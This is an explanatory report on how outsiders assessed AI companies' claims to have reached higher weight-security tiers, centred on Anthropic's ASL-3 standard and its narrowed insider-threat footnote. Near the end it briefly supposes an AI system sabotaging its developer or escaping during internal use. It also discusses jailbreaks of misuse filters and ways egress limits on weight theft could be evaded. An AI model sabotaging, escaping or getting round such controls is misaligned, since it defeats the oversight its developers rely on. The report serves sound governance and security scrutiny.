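# Outside scrutiny of AI developers' claims to have reached higher security tiers

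## What does it mean for an AI developer to claim a security tier?

A security tier is a named level of protection for an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, four of the companies that build the most capable models, have each published a safety framework, a policy that ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. Between May and August 2025, all four announced that their newest models might be dangerous in the wrong hands and that they had security measures in place to match. Outside researchers then tried to determine what the companies had promised and whether they had kept those promises. The researchers had little evidence beyond the companies' own documents, so much depends on how those documents are worded.

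### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. For a leading model, they fill terabytes of storage. The nonprofit research organization RAND supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report focuses on weights because they combine the data, computing power and improvements in method that go into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights gets the results of this work without doing it or paying for it. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent for about every 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how its parts fit together, but may be able to infer it from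 the weights.

Most customers don't have the weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface, or API. The developer can screen answers with classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful output), watch for suspicious use, or take the model down. It can do none of this once a thief runs a copy on other machines. A stolen model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but that is weak protection. Anthropic warns in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, of the "likely ease" of removing safeguards through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training.

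Nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### From "not dangerous" to "well guarded"

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) describes two ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can show that the system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, AI companies used the first argument. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, but that this would soon change.

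Anthropic was the first developer to claim a higher security tier, in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new protections against both misuse and theft. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI made its announcement about Grok 4 that same month, a month after releasing the model. In each case, the main worry was that the model might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons.

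The companies said their models might be dangerous, meaning that they could no longer rule out the danger. The dates of the announcements don't show when the danger began. Stein-Perlman had already argued that the companies' test reports did not support their claims that the models were harmless, and he notes that leading models were by then beating almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties.

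If a model cannot do much harm, its theft mostly hurts the company. Once the company concedes that the model may be dangerous but argues that its safeguards prevent harm, theft of the weights undermines that argument, because a thief can run the model without those safeguards. The company therefore has to prevent both misuse through the API and theft of the weights, and even excellent classifiers on the API do not prevent theft.

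The concern has since spread beyond biology. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### RAND's five levels

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, from national security officials to security staff at AI companies, and collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 should also stop every attacker that an SL3 system stops.

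| RAND level | Attackers it should likely stop | Does it cover insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | No |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | No |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies | Yes, including disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Yes |
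| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Yes |

SL3 is the first level to address insider threats, which RAND leaves out of SL2 despite calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Reducing them becomes a key goal at SL3, partly because an outsider who steals an employee's password or takes over an employee's laptop looks like that employee to the company's systems. Measures against insiders therefore also stop many outsiders. RAND's main recommendations for SL3 are to cut the number of people with access to the weights, to make authorized users work through software that hinders copying, and to build two independent layers of security so that the weights stay protected if one fails. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight.

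RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for data centers at that level.

The scale is imprecise. RAND presents its lists of measures as guidance for security teams and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so no company holds an SL3 certificate. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed over details at SL3 and fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, guessed in a talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but noted that none of this was public.

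Stein-Perlman thought the models of 2025 needed SL3, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. He thought real assurance would take SL5, but he did not think even a safety-minded company should build SL5 alone while less careful rivals pressed ahead. He believed theft of a 2025 model would raise the risk from biological weapons only "somewhat", and that almost all of the risk lay with later, stronger models. He thought the main reason to check the companies' claims was to learn whether they were honest, open and on course while the stakes were still fairly low.

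### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an if-then rule. If a model may have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have a certain protection in place or not go ahead. METR, a nonprofit AI safety organization, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework. Nine set capability thresholds, and eleven include measures to protect model weights. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI (2026) addresses such legal duties in a separate document and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

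In Anthropic's version from May 2025, one threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests each notably more capable model, and unless it can show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it treats the threshold as crossed. It must then meet two standards at the tier it calls ASL-3, a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. Staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company meets each standard, and two executives accept or reject the argument.

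If Anthropic's claim to meet the Security Standard is rejected, it may use temporary measures that give the same assurance, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If it cannot put such measures in place, it must delete the weights. Until it meets the standard, it may not train an equally or more capable model. Anthropic expected such drastic steps to be rare. Still, outsiders have reason enough to look closely at a claim of compliance, because Anthropic wrote the rule, applies it, can amend it, and faces these consequences if it finds that it falls short.

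OpenAI sets two thresholds in each risk area, High and Critical. A model rated High must have security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, even while it is still in development. The 2025 framework had no security standard for Critical and instead required OpenAI to halt further development until it had written one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

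Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. It uses RAND's numbers for these security levels, so its claims are the easiest to place on RAND's scale. OpenAI's High standard has no official RAND equivalent, and xAI describes the kind of thief it expects to stop without naming a tier.

Anthropic also numbers its tiers, which it calls AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but the numbers don't correspond exactly to RAND's SLs. ASL-2 is close to SL2, since both aim to stop opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 resembles SL3 in the outsiders it covers, such as organized criminals and corporate spies, but since May 2025 it has not covered insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND makes no such exception. Anthropic described ASL-4 as protection against theft by states, which Stein-Perlman reads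 as closer to SL5 than to SL4.

Anthropic has since stopped using ASL numbers for tiers it has yet to build. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the label for protections already in force. For more dangerous future capabilities, the policy recommends that the whole industry aim for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone.

### The four parts of a tier claim

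A developer's claim to have reached a higher security tier can mean a lot or very little. Outsiders can check it once they know which attackers, assets and places it covers, what evidence the company offers, and who decides whether the company meets the standard.

A phrase like "highly protected" is meaningless until the company says which attackers it has in mind. Frameworks list some groups as in scope and others as out of scope, and the exclusions need as much attention as the promises. Anthropic, for instance, excludes state programs that specifically target it, arguing that a model at this level would add little to what such programs can already do. That may well be true of the state itself, but Stein-Perlman objects that the state might sell the stolen weights, publish them or store them badly, and extremists could then get them. He adds that the companies avoid discussing this.

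The security tiers discussed here protect a model's weights. They do not necessarily protect the know-how behind it, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers separately. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. Weights are easier to protect, provided the company secures every copy. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public access through an API, and installations run by another organization. A poorly guarded copy in any one of these could let someone steal the weights, even if the other copies are secure. Developers also keep weights in cloud companies' data centers, and Anthropic requires itself to document how its models meet the standard even in a partner's environment.

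A company can support its claim to a security tier by publishing a list of controls, commissioning an audit, or hiring experts to attack its systems, or it can make the claim without offering evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy calls for plans to audit the security program, including independent checks of its threat analysis and tests by outside attackers of proven skill, but the findings go to management. The public gets key materials with the sensitive parts removed. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, and RAND accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share. But because of it, outsiders can hardly ever show that a claim is false, though they can often show that it lacks support.

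Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires anyone outside the company to agree before the company declares a standard met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination". They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic also asks outside experts for comment, mainly to improve its methods later, though on high-stakes questions it expects to ask before deciding. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

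### The outside observers

That has left the checking to a few people and groups. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and compares the frameworks with one another. It has a tie to one of them, since Anthropic designed its policy in the spirit of METR's original proposal. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on their safety practices. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drew attention to the change in how ASL-3 treats insiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument has taken place, questioned whether Anthropic can keep its promise in data centers that other companies own.

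## What did Anthropic say it had put in place in May 2025?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that its ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards were in force. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action". The company could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had not concluded that the model did so. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next tier, ASL-4, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, needed ASL-3.

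Anthropic had begun preparing earlier, after the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved somewhat on stand-in tasks for making biological weapons. It decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need it. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7, for instance on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", though he did not claim to know that it was risky (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic could go back to ASL-2 if further study cleared the model.

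All this hedging is about how dangerous the model is. Anthropic was more definite about its defenses, though it worded the claim more carefully for theft than for misuse. On misuse, Anthropic says it believes the new safeguards make it "robust to persistent attempts", which is the test in its Deployment Standard. On theft, it explains that the Security Standard requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and lists what it has done, but it never says in the report that it is highly protected. Readers still had good reason to think Anthropic was claiming this, because it announced that the standard was active, and under its own policy that should mean that two executives had accepted the argument for compliance.

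The misuse safeguards relied mainly on classifiers aimed at a narrow range of help with biological weapons. They did not cover every use of the models, as The Next Web later reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The rest of the announcement dealt with theft.

### Which thieves the standard covers

The Security Standard covers attacks by hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and, to a limited extent, Anthropic's own employees. It also covers attacks by state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.

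It does not cover state programs that single out Anthropic, for instance by recruiting an insider or devising a new chain of attacks. It also does not cover about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state that can build such chains on zero-days, flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights are also excluded, because of a change to a footnote eight days before the announcement.

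These boundaries are imprecise. In the body of its report, Anthropic excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" without giving a number. The security industry uses "APT" for skilled, well-funded intruders who stay inside a network for a long time, and applies the term to far more than ten groups. A ransomware gang rich enough to buy a zero-day might be in scope under the standard's own text but out of scope under the summary.

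Other short descriptions overstate the standard. In one passage of its policy, Anthropic describes the test as high protection against "non-state attackers", without mentioning the ten exceptions. Perrigo likewise wrote in TIME that the weights were now protected against theft by non-state actors, though Anthropic still judged itself vulnerable to nation states. Neither description indicates that some employees are out of scope. Anthropic also did not quantify "highly protected", for example by stating how often it expects a serious attempt by a criminal group to fail.

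### The controls, from break-in to exit

Anthropic groups attacks into six categories. Four are ways of getting in: taking over employees' devices, tampering with software or suppliers that the company relies on, breaking into offices or coercing staff, and attacking its cloud servers. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited access gains more. The sixth is exfiltration, or getting the data out. Anthropic then describes four controls in some detail, each aimed at a different part of an attack.

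Many break-ins start on an employee's laptop. Anthropic uses binary allowlisting there, which means that a device runs only programs on an approved list. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program hidden in it should not run because it is not on the list. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with software that watches devices for signs of attack, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Allowlisting does not help when a fake login page tricks someone into typing a password, because no new program has to run. For that, Anthropic relies on hardware security keys, small devices that employees need to log in.

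An attacker might also tamper with the company's code, or with outside software that the code depends on. Anthropic guards against this with change management. In the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, it requires extra reviews for some changes and assigns each critical part to a team. Every commit (a recorded change to the code) must carry a cryptographic signature that ties it to a particular person's key, so an intruder cannot easily pass off a change as a colleague's without stealing that key. The signature does not show that the change is harmless, so reviews are still needed. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic does not specify which changes get the extra human review.

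Under two-party control, anyone who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who controls only one employee's account should therefore not be able to get the weights. Anthropic had described this control as early as July 2023, and of the four it bears most directly on privilege escalation. Its effectiveness depends on the second person, who may see only a familiar name and a plausible reason. The control also guards against the employees whom the changed footnote leaves out, though Anthropic makes no promise about them.

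The last and most unusual control is a set of egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are kept. Anthropic says these controls turn the large size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. Security systems can detect a large flow of data as it starts to leave and cut it off.

The rate determines how long a thief needs to copy out a model's weights. If a hypothetical model's weights fill one terabyte, copying them at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, so a thief who started on a Saturday morning could finish before the office opened on Monday. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives the company far longer to notice. Text takes up much less data. At six bytes per English word, a 1-megabit-per-second connection still carries about 20,000 words per second, so a limit that greatly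 slows a thief can leave room for a good deal of ordinary traffic.

Such a limit can still fail. If the thief can use ten exits, each with its own 1-megabit limit, the theft takes about nine days instead of 93. If the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, sending them through one exit takes about 23 days. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a copy on a drive. How well the limit works depends on the total rate, whether it covers every way out, and how soon someone reacts.

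Anthropic published none of these figures. In May 2025 it called the egress controls "preliminary" and wrote that it expected, over time, to reach limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. The only benefit it reported so far was a side effect of setting limits, which required staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems and so improved their ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the egress limits were a step in that direction.

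Anthropic had announced most of the other controls in October 2024, when it published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3 and noted that many were already in place. The list includes allowlisting, multi-party approval for access to the weights, and honeypots, which are decoy systems (here containing fake model weights) that reveal an intruder who accesses them. All of these appear in some form in the May 2025 report. Egress limits were not on the 2024 list.

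The May report does not mention some of the planned measures, including several clearance levels for staff, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and sweeps of the offices for listening devices. Anthropic wrote that it was not naming every control, so these omissions do not prove that it dropped anything. But the first two measures would have limited what insiders can reach, and the report describes few protections against insiders beyond two-party control and general access rules.

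### How much evidence Anthropic gave

In its report, Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls and calls them new. In the shorter announcement, it writes only that its approach "involves more than 100 different security controls", which could include older ones. The count does not show how strong the security is, because a visitor log and a limit on outbound traffic might each count as one control, and a thief needs only one route that the controls do not block.

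The staffing figure is more useful because Anthropic had already said in its standard that it expected about 5 to 10% of employees to do security or "security-adjacent" work. Anthropic reported 5.2% and considered the commitment fulfilled. That is close to the bottom of the range. In a company of 1,000 people, it would mean 52 in security, two more than the minimum. The result also depends on which jobs count as security-adjacent, a term Anthropic did not define. If it left out a few borderline jobs, the share could fall below 5%. A fast-growing company also has to keep hiring security staff to stay at the same percentage.

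Anthropic also listed four certificates. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor checks over a period of time whether a company's controls work as described. ISO 27001 covers the management of information security, ISO 42001 the management of AI systems, and CSA STAR Level 2 the security of cloud services. These certificates involve outside audits, and lacking them would be a bad sign for a company in Anthropic's position. But they are general standards for many kinds of companies, and they cannot show that Anthropic had moved up a tier. The lower ASL-2 standard, which Anthropic reprints at the end of the same report, already lists SOC 2 as an example of the outside validation it calls for.

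The best evidence would be an independent test of the ASL-3 controls themselves. Anthropic reported that earlier third-party audits of its "initial ASL-3 design" had produced important suggestions for improving it. It did not name the auditors, publish their findings or specify which suggestions it had adopted. A design audit also covers less than an audit of a working system, because an auditor can approve a rule that two people must authorize access without checking whether staff follow it.

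The standard requires Anthropic only to develop plans for checks of its controls, including an audit of a sample of the controls in operation and attacks by independent experts of proven skill. Anthropic reported that simulated attacks had uncovered oversights in its controls, and it promised regular testing by outside experts. It did not report that anyone had completed the sample audit before May 22.

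The standard has four main criteria, and the one on security frameworks has five parts. The table shows what Anthropic published under each and what remained unknown.

| Criterion | Evidence published in May 2025 | What an outsider still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Attackers in and out of scope, six kinds of attack, a mention of outside consultation and simulated attacks | Who the consultants were, and which simulated attacks succeeded |
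| Access controls | Two-party control, hardware keys, encryption, separated networks | How many people can request access to the weights, and how often a request is refused |
| Lifecycle security | Allowlisting, signed commits, vetted hardware suppliers, scans of outside software | How many devices and repositories are exempt |
| Monitoring | Central logs, automatic alerts, honeypots, preliminary egress limits | The permitted rate of egress, and how fast staff react to an alert |
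| Resourcing | 5.2% of employees | Which jobs count, and how many of them concern the weights |
| Existing guidance | Four certificates, and use of guidelines from the US standards agency NIST | Whether controls that satisfy general standards would stop the attackers in scope |
| Audits | A statement that third parties had reviewed the initial design | Who they were, what they found, and whether the finished controls work |
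| Third-party environments | A list of controls that partners must have | Whether each partner has them, and whether the promise extends to a cloud company's own staff |

Anthropic could reasonably keep some of the unknowns in the right-hand column secret, since publishing the egress rate or a list of exempt machines would help a thief plan. But it could have named its auditors, defined "security-adjacent" or stated whether an outsider had tested the finished controls. Those details would have helped readers judge the claim while being of little use to an attacker.

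Anthropic acknowledged a weakness that companies rarely publicize when it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An exception is a permitted departure from a rule, such as a computer that may run programs outside the approved list because an engineer needs them. A bypass is a way around a control. Every large organization has some of both, but they matter much more on a server that holds the weights, where an exemption could defeat several controls at once, than on a laptop in the sales department. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions it had or where they were. Another of its next steps was to get a better view of whether staff were resolving them on time.

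Anthropic also wrote that its first version of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it was not claiming total assurance. It wanted to find and fix new risks faster, automate more of its checks, and bring in outside experts more often. In the announcement, it also promised to keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats", which its standard had just stopped covering. These admissions make the report more believable, because a company that only wanted to look good would have left them out. They also mean that Anthropic declared the standard met while part of the work was unfinished. The standard permits this because it requires high protection, not perfection, but it leaves Anthropic to decide how much work can remain unfinished.

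### The first outside verdicts

The earliest reactions focused more on who would enforce the promise than on the controls. On the day of the release, Perrigo pointed out that the only outside penalty Anthropic would face for breaking its policy was harm to its reputation. He also wrote that Anthropic had kept to the policy so far.

The publication Obsolete was harsher the same day. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) argued that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and had now reached ASL-3 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers work. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included tests to warn that a model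 was nearing those thresholds, and that these were missing. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at will, saying that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure is real, but it takes place entirely within the company's own governance. The dispute affects how far a reader should rely on a standard that Anthropic can revise, though it has no direct bearing on whether a thief could take the weights of Opus 4.

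Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was much warmer about the decision to act early. In *Claude 4 You* (2025), he argued that if a company might need a protection soon, it needs it now, and that Anthropic had passed an important test by not looking for a technical excuse to wait. He hoped Anthropic would feel free to step back to ASL-2 if the model proved less dangerous, since a company that never has too much security probably has too little. He found the controls on the weights "rather obvious" and questioned only whether they went far enough. He would have gone somewhat further, and he objected to the late change on insiders.

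Mowshowitz also reported that researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, spent six hours attacking the new misuse safeguards and found a simple, repeatable trick that got them past the filter on requests. They needed only access to the model. Anthropic's own bounty program had already found one universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and according to Perrigo the company fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. Nobody outside could run a comparable test on the security of the model's weights without Anthropic's invitation, because an uninvited attempt to steal them would be a crime. The misuse safeguards therefore had a public record of failures and repairs within days, but the lack of any such record for the weights is not evidence that they were better protected.

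The most direct assessment of the security claim came in August 2025, when Stein-Perlman compared the four companies in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He understood Anthropic to be claiming high protection against organized cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, among others. Measuring that claim against RAND's SL3, he wrote, "If true, that's adequate."

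Stein-Perlman doubted that Anthropic's claim was true. His objection was that it excluded insiders with access, not that a control was missing. He thought that this exclusion probably covered many employees, and that many outside attackers could hack one of them. If he is right, a criminal gang could get in through an excluded employee's account, even though Anthropic lists such gangs as in scope.

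## Was the insider-threat scope narrowed so that the standard could be met?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company announced that ASL-3 was in force. Anthropic's policy updates page calls it "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The footnote specifies which employees Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing model weights. The amendment excluded from that group everyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

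The day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". He also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before it changed the footnote. Comparing the published versions confirms that Anthropic lowered the bar, but we can only infer why it did so and whether it was in breach beforehand.

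### How the wording changed

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to making theft unlikely for "non-state attackers" and expensive for states. Its definition of non-state attackers mentioned hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but not employees. Anthropic instead dealt with employees by listing measures, and it exempted no group of insiders. Insider-threat programs had to require more than one person's agreement, staff were to work with the weights through managed interfaces rather than download them, and an in-house team of attackers had to help test for insider threats.

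In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the standard to define more clearly which attackers it had to stop. The list included "internal employees", and a footnote excluded only one rare kind of insider, so nearly all of the company's own staff were still in scope. Anthropic moved the specific insider measures to a separate, non-binding list of plans, which left the standard vaguer about what the company had to do. It explained that it wanted requirements that were "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

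Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, changed several capability thresholds but not the wording on insiders. Anthropic replaced that version six weeks later.

| Version | Effective date | What Anthropic promised on insiders | Which insiders it excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Programs "hardened to require multi-party controls" | None |
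| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

Anthropic dropped "highly" from the exclusion and added "or". The old wording excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, while the new wording excludes anyone who is either sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic now defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access to them. An employee who has no such access and cannot request it counts as a basic insider, even if they are a skilled hacker.

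As a result, employees with access are now out of scope if they steal out of anger or greed, with no state involved, or if a criminal gang or rival company bribes or threatens them into stealing. Employees who spy for a state are out of scope too, however clumsy they are and whether or not their jobs involve the weights. The employees still in scope are mostly those who would have the most trouble reaching the weights.

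Anthropic's old footnote spoke of mitigating "most" insider risk. Employees with access to the systems surely account for most of the risk that an insider will steal the weights, so a company that leaves them out can hardly claim to have met that description. Anthropic could make the strained argument that the word "most" left room to exclude them. In the changelog at the end of version 2.2, it writes that only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders had been "explicitly excluded", which leaves room for the idea that it had excluded others by implication.

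Anthropic does not explain the phrase "systems that process model weights", which determines how many people the change affects. It might mean the servers that hold the weights, which few people may be able to reach. Greenblatt guessed that it covers any employee who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted API, and that this could be a large share of the technical staff. Some outside readers guessed 50 to 100 people. An Anthropic employee later wrote in an online discussion that they had taken the phrase to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, but that they had asked around and were still not sure why the footnote was worded that way. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

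The definitions also overlap. A researcher who lacks access but can request it is a basic insider on the first count and a sophisticated one on the second. Anthropic presumably means her to count as sophisticated. In its October 2024 plans, it said it would replace standing, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access granted on request. If it has done so, the people who can request access may include nearly everyone who ever needs to work with the weights directly.

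Although the edit was short, calling its effect minor is hard to defend, because the employees Anthropic removed from the insider-threat scope are the ones best placed to steal the weights.

### Anthropic's reasons, and Greenblatt's replies

Anthropic argued that guarding against employees with access would do little about the two dangers that trigger the ASL-3 Security Standard: a model that helps with biological and similar weapons, which was the concern with Opus 4, and a model that can fully do the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It did not argue that these employees are trustworthy or that guarding against them would be too hard.

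On weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The reasoning has limits but is plausible, because a working jailbreak posted online can give thousands of people the unguarded model in a day, whereas a thief may keep the stolen copy private. Anthropic added that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model, too few to change the risk much.

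Greenblatt replied that a thief need not be interested in weapons. As models become more valuable, more people have reason to steal them for other purposes, and the copies may then spread. A stolen copy can also become more dangerous as people get better at drawing abilities out of existing models. Theft is also harder to undo than a jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the universal jailbreak that its bounty program found, but it cannot fix a copy on someone else's computer.

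The small number of potential thieves is not very reassuring either, because it takes only one person to publish the weights. The unguarded model would then be permanently available to at least as many people as after a jailbreak. Anthropic's argument works better if most thieves would keep the weights to themselves, but Anthropic offered no evidence that they would.

If theft adds little to the risk from biological weapons, it is also not obvious why the policy requires a security standard for that threshold. An employee with access starts much closer to the weights than any outsider. Anthropic might argue that outside attackers deserve more attention because they vastly outnumber its employees, but given that difference in access, the numbers are weak evidence of which group is more likely to succeed.

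In the same online discussion, the Anthropic employee took a more relaxed view, saying that their main worry about models at this level was lone terrorists and small groups, and that security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain them. This position is coherent, but it closely matches Anthropic's description of its lower tier, the ASL-2 Security Standard, as a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". It is therefore a reason to question whether the model needed ASL-3 security at all, and not only a reason to exclude some employees from its scope.

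Greenblatt conceded that he was "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that security matters less at the biological threshold, and he did not think a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 would be a big deal. Anthropic had already shown some caution by applying the standard to Opus 4 when it merely could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. He still guessed that, without any safeguards, the models of the day would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year. He also thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be over the threshold, and that their developers had much weaker protections in place.

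Greenblatt was much more critical of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. Anthropic had written that the threats from it "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and involve AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Greenblatt argued that a model able to replace a junior researcher would be fast, cheap and better than people at some tasks, so a reckless or hostile competitor could use a stolen copy to speed up its own AI development. He guessed that such a model would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and he read the forecast *AI 2027* as implying a factor of about two.

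Anthropic's argument that theft is generally not the threat looks odd given its own policy, which requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, a standard against theft, for a model that can automate a junior researcher's work. For such a model, the policy also requires a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, but it does not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

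The risk of sabotage by an AI system may even be a reason to keep strong controls on insiders. An AI system that does a researcher's work will probably need much of a researcher's access, and a control that stops a dishonest employee from copying the weights may also stop a misbehaving model. In 2023, Anthropic grouped theft with the danger of a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". It considered an escape unlikely at ASL-3 but recognized that secure storage could help with both problems.

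Greenblatt's broadest objection was that a tier has to be good enough for every model it covers, not just the first one to enter it. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security could remain in place until a model was about to substantially help state weapons programs or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined this acceleration in terms of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that the effective compute behind leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A dramatic acceleration would be two years of such growth in one, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

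Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not have to move to ASL-4 until AI was making research about five times as fast, and that it might be late to notice when this happened. A model like that would be extremely valuable to steal, yet Anthropic would still not have committed to protecting it from employees with access. He suggested requiring ASL-4 security as soon as a model can automate junior research work. He noted that even this security would not withstand an all-out effort by a state.

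None of this was pressing for Opus 4, which triggered ASL-3 because of weapons, but it became more so within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new version as requiring protection against insider threats again, which would mean the exclusion lasted a little over nine months.

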